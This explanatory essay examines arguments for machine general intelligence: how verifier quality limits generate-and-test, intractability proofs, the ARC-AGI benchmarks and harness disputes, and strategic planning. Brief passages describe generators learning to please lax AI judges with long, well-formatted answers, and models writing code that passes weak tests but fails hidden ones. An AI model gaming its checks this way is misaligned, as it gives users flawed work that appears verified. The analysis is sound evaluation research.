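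This is a persuasive criticism of Campbell's account of artists. The engineering argument is less vulnerable to it, because it requires only that generate-and-test can produce plans and inventions, whether or not people work that way. A system could also revise its own test between rounds, but then something must judge whether the new test is better than the old one, and the argument includes no explanation of where that judgement comes from.

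### The arithmetic of a verifier

Generate-and-test can succeed with a poor generator. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is good, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 10,000 attempts include at least one good candidate is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

The system will almost certainly produce a good candidate, and on average it will produce ten. It then has to recognise them. If the verifier passes every good candidate but also passes a fraction *f* of the bad ones, and a fraction *p* of all candidates is good, then

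$$\text{share of accepted candidates that are good} = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With *p* at 0.001 and *f* at 0.01, the share is only about 9%. The verifier accepts the ten good candidates along with about 100 of the 9,990 bad ones. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger computing budget produces more good candidates and more impostors in the same proportion. A better verifier or a better generator does help:

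| Good candidates | Bad candidates that pass | Good ones accepted, per 10,000 tries | Bad ones accepted | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 10 | 0 | 100% |

If two checks each pass 1% of bad candidates and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of bad candidates will pass both. If the second check misses the same mistakes as the first, it will catch almost no additional bad candidates.

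Experiments with real models are consistent with this. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers from a model for each problem in a set of mathematics problems. For many problems, the correct answer appeared, but only rarely. In such cases, choosing the most common answer would miss the correct one, but a reliable verifier would find it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of an unreliable verifier. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, used the benchmark's tests as the verifier, and then applied a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the benchmark's tests but failed the hidden ones. Some did so often enough that even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the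 time.

Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm done by accepting a faulty program. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When a faulty program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number for a weak model can be zero. The models they tested are now old, and stronger ones write far better programs. Better models raise the cap on accuracy, but the cap remains wherever a verifier accepts wrong answers.

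### Trained models can propose and judge candidates

Blind variation alone would be hopeless for most problems. There are about $10^{99}$ ways to fill a 50-character line with the symbols on a keyboard, and very few of them are useful lines of code. Evolution worked despite producing a huge number of failures, but an engineer can't test that many candidates. A trained model makes generating and testing candidates practical because it has learned what programs look like, so most of its candidates are at least plausible. If training raises the share of good candidates to one in 1,000, a verifier can test them until it finds a good one.

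The same model can do this for contracts, proofs and chemical recipes, since all of them appear in its training text. It can also learn from its own searches. One prize-winning system in the 2025 ARC competition trained a language model on records of its earlier attempts, with no human-written solutions, and the model became better at proposing programs.

A verifier alone is not enough. Anyone can quickly check whether a key opens an encrypted file, but a wrong key gives no hint of how close it was, so a generator can't improve on its guesses. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, discusses whether every problem with an easily checked solution is also easy to solve. It argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits of a "yes" answer, while encryption stays secure. The practical problems presumably have patterns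 that a model can learn, whereas good encryption is designed to have none.

Chollet and colleagues say the AI of 2025 could reliably automate a kind of task under two conditions: the training text must cover the necessary knowledge, and the task must provide feedback that a machine can verify. They think human reasoning depends less on knowledge than a model's does. If so, trained models will be worst at proposing ideas in new fields, where inventions matter most. But one of the competition's systems, which had only 76,000 weights and learned each puzzle from scratch, solved 20% of the first set, so broad knowledge is not always essential, at least for small puzzles.

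Judging is the less secure half of this premise. Where no mechanical check exists, developers often use a second model to assess the candidates. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which such judges scored longer answers higher, and in which citations and formatting affected the scores whether or not the content was correct. A generator trained to score well with such a judge may learn to write long, well-formatted answers instead of good ones. People have similar weaknesses, so these findings don't prove that a model can never judge well. But a model's approval is poor evidence until someone has compared it with actual results.

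### A feasible amount of training is enough

A neural network can represent almost any behaviour. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. So weights that would let a network plan and invent may well exist, but the theorem gives no method for finding them.

Finding suitable weights can be extremely hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 proof that, even for a network with only two hidden units and one output, deciding whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every case quickly. But the proof concerns the worst case, and developers routinely train networks with billions of weights because the data they care about are much easier.

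#### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues went further and offered a proof that learning human-like thought from data is intractable. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't dispute premise 2. They argue that something possible in principle can still be infeasible in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data are pairs, each with a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance:

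$$h - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

In this condition, *h* is the probability that *A* responds to a randomly drawn situation *s* as a person might. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of human behaviours for *s*, so the fraction is the score a random guesser would get. The margin ε may shrink, but not too fast, as the length *n* of the situation's description grows. Ingenia only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

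The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which.
3. Give these strings to Ingenia's method as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were behaviours.
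4. Test the resulting program on fresh strings. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But an earlier proof established that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed would become astronomical in realistically complex situations. They argue that any AI built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They extend the conclusion to broad abilities such as reasoning and problem solving.

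The theorem assumes that the method must work for any distribution of situations and behaviours that a computer could sample efficiently, including distributions that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. In step 3, the proof gives Ingenia's method arbitrary strings of bits, although the method was supposed to learn only from human behaviour. A method could fail on those strings and still succeed with people.

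Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly obey grammar. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the same lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems.

Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", so the proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

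To repair the proof, a defender would have to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable and show that it is essential to human thought. People can encrypt a message with a secret code, for instance, and no learner could predict the result, but a machine could plan without being able to guess secret codes. The defender would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

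Guerzhoy's reply shows that the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues fails as a proof about human thought. As Guerzhoy acknowledges, the reply doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right to reject the idea that AGI is inevitable. Their theorem is also about whether a machine can behave like a person, and a machine could devise a better plan than a person without being able to predict what that person would do.

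#### When the future does not resemble the data

Landgrebe and Smith also object to premise 5 for a reason that doesn't depend on worst cases. Training prepares a model for situations drawn from the same distribution as its data. They argue that people and societies keep changing in ways that no past sample captures, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

They express this through the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over many possible histories differs from what happens over time in a single history. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. Average wealth across players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times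 the starting sum because of a few very lucky players, while the typical player has about half of one percent left.

A strategist who relied on the average would be ruined, but one who knows the odds can work out that staking only a quarter of their wealth each round turns the typical result into a gain of about 0.6% a round. So it can be possible to plan for a non-ergodic process. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example is much simpler than a real society, where nobody knows the odds and the odds themselves change.

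Learning only from the past is a real difficulty, but human strategists face it too. They cope because some patterns persist and because they notice when their expectations fail. A machine that keeps testing its ideas against new observations could do the same. The difficulty remains serious for a model that learns once and never updates.

### Why checkable fields should yield first

The engineering argument is strongest where a verifier is accurate, fast and cheap to run. A proof checker is close to ideal because it doesn't accept false proofs, and a wrong attempt uses only computing time. The verifier can also supply training rewards that improve the generator. Program tests are nearly as fast but miss some errors. We should therefore expect machines to produce new results first in mathematics and soon after in programming.

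Laboratory science is harder because each test takes time. If an experiment lasts a week, a laboratory testing 10,000 candidates one at a time would need 192 years. If an AI generated candidates that were right one time in ten, the laboratory would need 22 experiments for a 90% chance of at least one success. Progress in such fields therefore depends much more on the quality of the proposals than on their number.

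Strategy is harder still, because a company can't launch the same product 10,000 times to see which plan works best, and its rivals will react to whatever it does. A planner therefore has to test most candidate plans against a world model, an internal description of how an environment works that lets a system predict the results of actions. Any error in the world model, like a lax verifier, lets through plans that work in the model but fail in reality. A thorough search makes this worse because it is more likely to find the plans that exploit the error.

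People may disagree for decades about whether a new theory in history or a change of direction in art is good. Experts still seem to judge such things better than chance. If premises 1 and 2 are true, a machine could have that judgement as well. But premises 3 to 5 do not explain how to train that judgement without a reliable signal of success. It might carry over from fields where checking is easy, or a model might learn it from experts' recorded judgements, along with their mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out whether either happens.

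## Abstraction: inferring rules from unfamiliar situations

A planner that tests plans against a world model must first work out how its environment behaves. In an unfamiliar situation, this takes abstraction. For example, a child learns to twist the lid off a jam jar, then twists the cap of a water bottle. The child has ignored the jar's size, colour and contents and kept the rule that twisting a lid opens the container.

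A system can also reach a right answer without abstraction. It can recall a stored answer, or it can interpolate, estimating an answer from similar known cases, as an estate agent does when setting a flat's price between those of two similar flats that sold last month. It can also rely on surface features that usually accompany the right answer. For example, a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "altogether" will often be right without understanding the problem.

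To distinguish abstraction from recall, surface matching and interpolation, researchers change everything about a task except its rule. Recall fails because the answer is new, and surface matching fails if familiar features now point to the wrong answer. Interpolation is harder to rule out because it depends on what the system has seen before. A puzzle that requires abstraction from a person who has never seen a similar one may require only interpolation from a model trained on a million similar puzzles.

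### One puzzle, two rules

A puzzle made of coloured grids might give two examples and a test. In the first example, the starting grid contains a red shape of one cell and a blue shape of three cells, and the finished grid contains only the blue shape. In the second, the red shape has two cells and the blue shape has four, and again only the blue shape remains. The test grid has a red shape of five cells and a blue shape of two.

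The rules "keep the blue shape" and "keep the largest shape" both fit the two examples, but on the test grid the colour rule leaves the blue shape and the size rule leaves the red one. A careful designer would eliminate the colour rule by adding an example in which a large green shape survives and a small blue one disappears.

"Delete the smallest shape" is still a possible rule. When every grid has exactly two shapes, it gives the same result as "keep the largest shape", so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used. Telling them apart requires a grid with at least three shapes, where only "keep the largest shape" would leave a single shape.

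### Puzzles that come with examples

Chollet published a large set of such puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the series. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so that solvers can't rely on recall, and gives too few examples for statistical learning to work.

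The first competition, in 2020, went to a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Language models did worse, taking four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that the foundation used 100 private puzzles to check for overfitting, which is learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of the general rule. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the format was not new to the model.

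ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid puzzles as the first version but requires longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Competition entries had to run on limited hardware, and commercial models soon did much better. By December, GPT-5.2 inside Poetiq's harness had solved 75% of the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

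ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now saturated or close to it. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed ten entries tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### How training can defeat a static puzzle

Some of that progress may have come from familiarity with the benchmark. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt presented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. The model still wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, and both were correct. It could not have deduced the colours from the numbers alone, so its training data almost certainly included ARC data.

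A model may know the colour code without having seen the particular puzzle. But the technical paper describes a subtler way that training can prepare a model for hidden puzzles, even if none have leaked. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains it on the successful reasoning, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the training data cover the likely rules so densely that few hidden puzzles require anything new. The foundation believes something like this has happened with both versions, whether or not developers intended it.

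Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this on its own, because they resemble the public ones. A model with this training still has to select and combine rules for a grid it has never seen, and its score reflects how well it does that. But the score can no longer show how well the model handles unfamiliar rules.

### Games that state no rules or goals

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games built by an in-house studio, in March 2026. Each game has at least six levels, shown as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on any cell. A model's prompt says that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what any key does.

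The foundation designed the games to require four abilities:

- **Exploration:** obtaining information by acting, since the game volunteers very little.
- **Modelling:** turning observations into a world model.
- **Goal-setting:** working out which future state is worth aiming for.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a sequence of actions that leads there, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

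Only modelling has a close counterpart in the static puzzles. The designer of a static puzzle picks the examples, and a good designer picks ones that eliminate the wrong rules. In a game, the player has to create such examples. A player who is unsure whether colour or size matters must devise and run an experiment to find out which.

The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would not help. To test for novelty, they judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. To exclude lucky wins, they generally required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they let some opening levels be easier. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

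Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, whose developers must agree not to retain the data, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The paper describes the private games as harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so training on games similar to the public ones should help less than it did with the static puzzles.

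### How people did

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got no instructions and only one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

This is the basis for its statement that people can solve 100% of the games, which does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which counts 458 participants, lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Overall, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI later estimated from these records that the average tester would score 48% under the benchmark's formula.

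### The scoring formula

The formula measures how few actions a player needs compared with people. For each level, the foundation ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and takes the median as the human baseline, *h*. If the AI uses *a* actions, and the game has *n* levels of which it completes the first *k*, then

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}\right), \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

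$S_l$ is the score for level *l*, which is zero if the AI doesn't finish the level, and *E* is the score for the game. Later levels count for more because they require a fuller grasp of the rules. The benchmark score is the average of *E* over all the games. (The paper prints the square outside the first minimum, which would allow 132% on a level, but its text gives the limit as 115%.)

Suppose an AI finishes four levels of a six-level game:

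| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 115% (limited from 156%) |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | unfinished | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 50 | unreached | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 5.95 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 28%. However quick the AI had been, the first term in the formula for *E* would have capped its score at 10/21, or 48%, because the weights of the four levels it completed add up to only 10.

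Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily. An AI that finished every level of every game with twice the human number of actions would score 25%. A score of 63% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or from finishing fewer levels with the same number of actions as people, so the score is not the share of games that a system solved.

The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so on the last level of a hard game it may be based on two or three unusually successful players. In April 2026 the foundation switched from using the second-best player to using the median, but the changes it made then raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The formula counts only moves that affect the game as actions, so a model can reason for as long as its budget allows before each move without lowering its score.

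### From under 1% to 7.8%

At release, the best models scored close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored close to zero, with 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays of the two models playing the public games, along with their written reasoning, and describes three patterns of failure. In the most common one, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to rotate the container first and then dip it to reproduce a target picture.

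A different failure came from the models' training. They kept mistaking new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 judged a game about key combinations by its appearance alone and took it for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks.

The models also won levels without correctly inferring their rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanism, which involved matching and pushing shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept using its original theory and never recovered.

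For this analysis, coding agents first compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the scored runs, so the analysis used its reasoning from a separate mode, which may not match exactly what happened when it scored 0.43%.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and about two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI found its own model's score odd, because the model had just solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so it examined the harness.

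### The dispute over the harness

The foundation had deliberately kept its harness simple because of an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, then ran them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a tailored harness at least partly measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote it, and that official scores should come from models without a tailored harness.

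OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the simple harness affected Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

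OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted much of this. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but thought general settings available to every customer were fair. Different settings make comparisons between providers less exact, which he considered acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

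The headline comparison in that article was still unsound because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones. The foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The technical paper says the private games are, while the ARC Prize testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. With the simple harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper.

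When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways. The standard harness lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

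| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to the widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. In the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

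The row for no effort suggests that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation, since there should be little reasoning to preserve at that setting. Keeping a good record of what has happened probably matters at least as much. But Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same kind of adapter, so most of Astra's success with it must come from the model.

Which score is right depends on the comparison. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory its developer designed for it. It now reports both scores. For comparisons with people, the adapter has the advantage of reproducing the human testers' situation more closely than the standard harness does. The testers had no notepad and could not run code,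 but they kept their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter's drawback is that the preserved reasoning is hidden, so nobody outside OpenAI can inspect what the model carried forward.

Some harnesses give a model much more help than people had. PRO-LONG, for example, stores the full history of a game in a file and lets the model write and run code to search it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than two more specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, for similar scores. If a model has a searchable memory, elaborate harnesses built for the games, such as Schema, therefore seem to increase token use more than ability.

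With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted.

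### The notes Astra wrote for itself

Astra's notes are some of the best evidence of how it played. In the standard harness, it developed a compact shorthand for each game without being taught one. In a game with extending arms, it identified each mechanism by its colour number. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the turn number and the player's position, direction and whether it was carrying anything.

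Astra's notes reduce a frame of 4,096 cells to a few objects, their states and the actions that change them. This is abstraction in the sense of keeping what matters for the next decision. Astra had to write down any plan that spanned several moves, because the standard harness discards its private reasoning. The notes therefore differ from explanations that a model gives after the fact, which may have little to do with how it reached an answer.

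Inside PRO-LONG, where it could run code, Astra turned its theories into programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had not made this kind of check when it carried its teleporting theory into the second level.

### The November scores and the 2026 prize

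By late November several models had scored at or near the top of the scale. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page doesn't state which harness was used, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% to a provider adapter and gives it 70.3% with the standard harness. Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness at 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

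Some smaller models do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. A model can therefore be good at finding a rule in examples chosen for it and still fail almost completely when it has to find the examples itself, though some of the difference may come from the harness.

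The foundation announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Entrants had to publish their code and run their systems offline. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, up from 24% the previous year. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports this score. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

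*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked entry, whose agents use an open model on a single graphics card. They try a few actions at a time, then write down which rules they have confirmed, which they have ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without adjusting any weights on the test games. However, much of the method came from Frieder, who designed it for these games. Under the foundation's own criteria, the result is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence than a similar score from an unprepared model would be.

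### Whether a right answer shows the intended rule

Several rules gave the same answer to the puzzle about red and blue shapes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who also sits on the panel that reviews the foundation's testing policy, has worked on this problem with several colleagues. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and each puzzle has three test grids.

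A solver who succeeds on most of the variations has probably grasped "inside and outside", rather than happened on a shortcut that works for a single puzzle. People did consistently well on them, and far better than GPT-4 or the best specialised programs of the time.

In a 2025 paper, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Mitchell's group had reasoning models, including o3, state the rule in words as well as produce the finished grid. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people in accuracy. But their stated rules often relied on surface shortcuts, and captured the intended idea much less often than people's did.

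Presenting the puzzles as text makes some of these shortcuts possible. ARC files encode blue as 1 and red as 2, so the rule "keep the shape with the lower number" would fit both examples in the earlier puzzle. A person looking at coloured squares would have no reason to think of that rule.

When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but a substantial share of their stated rules were still right. They had found the rule but failed to draw the grid correctly. A test that counts only correct grids would therefore underrate these models on images, while overrating them in the earlier case.

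The rule given in a model's explanation is imperfect evidence of the rule it used, because the two may differ, as they sometimes do in people. An unintended rule isn't always worse than the intended one, since it may also predict every case correctly. It becomes a problem if it stops working when the situation changes.

The later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game create that change by combining earlier mechanisms in new ways, so a false theory that worked on the first level will probably fail on the second or third, as it did for Opus 4.7. Astra completed nearly every level of 55 unfamiliar games, mostly with fewer actions than people took, and is very unlikely to have done so with badly wrong theories. The models in Mitchell's 2025 study were also several generations older. Repeating the study with current models would still be useful, since a rule that works throughout one game may not carry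 over to anything else.

The private games are new, but ARC-AGI-3 had been public for five months when Astra appeared, so developers could have trained models on games of the same general type. The foundation's policy is to monitor the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage, but this would not detect such training. Nothing published about Astra shows that its developers did this. The history of the first two versions is a reason to test models in other kinds of unfamiliar environments before concluding how general the ability is.

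### Why the foundation does not call it AGI

The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do. It had also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it kept to that. (It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test invention.)

Its reason is that the games have a narrow format, a fixed set of mechanisms and a definite way to win. They are also deterministic, so a player who presses a key and sees a block move knows that the same key will move it again whenever the game is in the same state. Someone who cuts a price and sees sales rise can't be as sure that the cut would work again, because the weather may have caused the rise, and a competitor may cut its own price next week.

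## Strategy: choosing a course of action under uncertainty and opposition

The ARC-AGI-3 games leave out luck and rivals, but most strategic decisions involve both. Suppose a baker is deciding whether to take a stall at a Saturday market, where a rival baker could rent the next stall. "There is a 70% chance of fine weather" is a forecast. "Book the stall, bake 80 loaves and arrive by six" is a plan, a sequence of steps. Putting the warm bread at the front of the stall is a tactic, a way of doing well in one situation. The baker's strategy covers what to aim for, such as quick profit or regular customers, and what to do in each situation that might arise, including those the rival creates.

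Someone can be good at one of these and bad at the others. An excellent forecaster, for example, might run a stall badly. AI tests also differ in which of these skills they measure.

### The mathematics of a strategic choice

If the baker sells bread, they make $200 in fine weather and lose $100 in rain. The expected profit is 0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $100 = $110, which beats the $0 from staying at home. When one decision leads to another, the value of a situation depends on the situations that can follow it:

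$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + V(s')\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action, *P* is the probability that the action leads to a new state *s′*, and *R* is the immediate gain. The value of a state, *V*, is what the best action yields on average, counting the immediate gain and the value of the new state.

The rival changes the calculation because the probabilities now depend on someone who is also choosing. Suppose that selling bread at the market would attract the rival, who also bakes bread, but selling cakes would not:

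| Baker's choice | Rival's reply | Fine weather | Rain | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Stays away | $200 | −$100 | $110 |
| Bread | Sells bread too | $20 | −$100 | −$16 |
| Cakes | Stays away | $100 | −$60 | $52 |

Bread is the best choice only if the rival does nothing. A baker who expects a reply should sell cakes.

The baker may not know whether the rival can make cakes too. A planner in this position has to assign probabilities to the possibilities and update them as evidence arrives. If competition from the rival would turn the $52 profit into an $11 loss, selling cakes has a positive expected profit unless the baker thinks the rival is more than about 83% likely to sell them too. At 50%, the expected profit is $20.50. Finding out in advance what the rival will do would raise it to $26, so the baker should be willing to pay up to $5.50 for that information.

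Opponents can also learn from a player's habits. If a poker player bets only with good cards, opponents soon learn to fold. An opponent who calls a pot-sized bet risks one pot to win two, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The best policy is therefore partly random, and it covers every hand the player might hold. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus, which computes policies of this kind, beat professionals at six-player poker.

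### Why long plans need abstraction and reliability

With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about 3,200 years. If the task divides into four independent stages of five steps, the computer can search each stage separately. Each stage has 10⁵ sequences, so the whole search takes 400,000 checks and less than a thousandth of a second.

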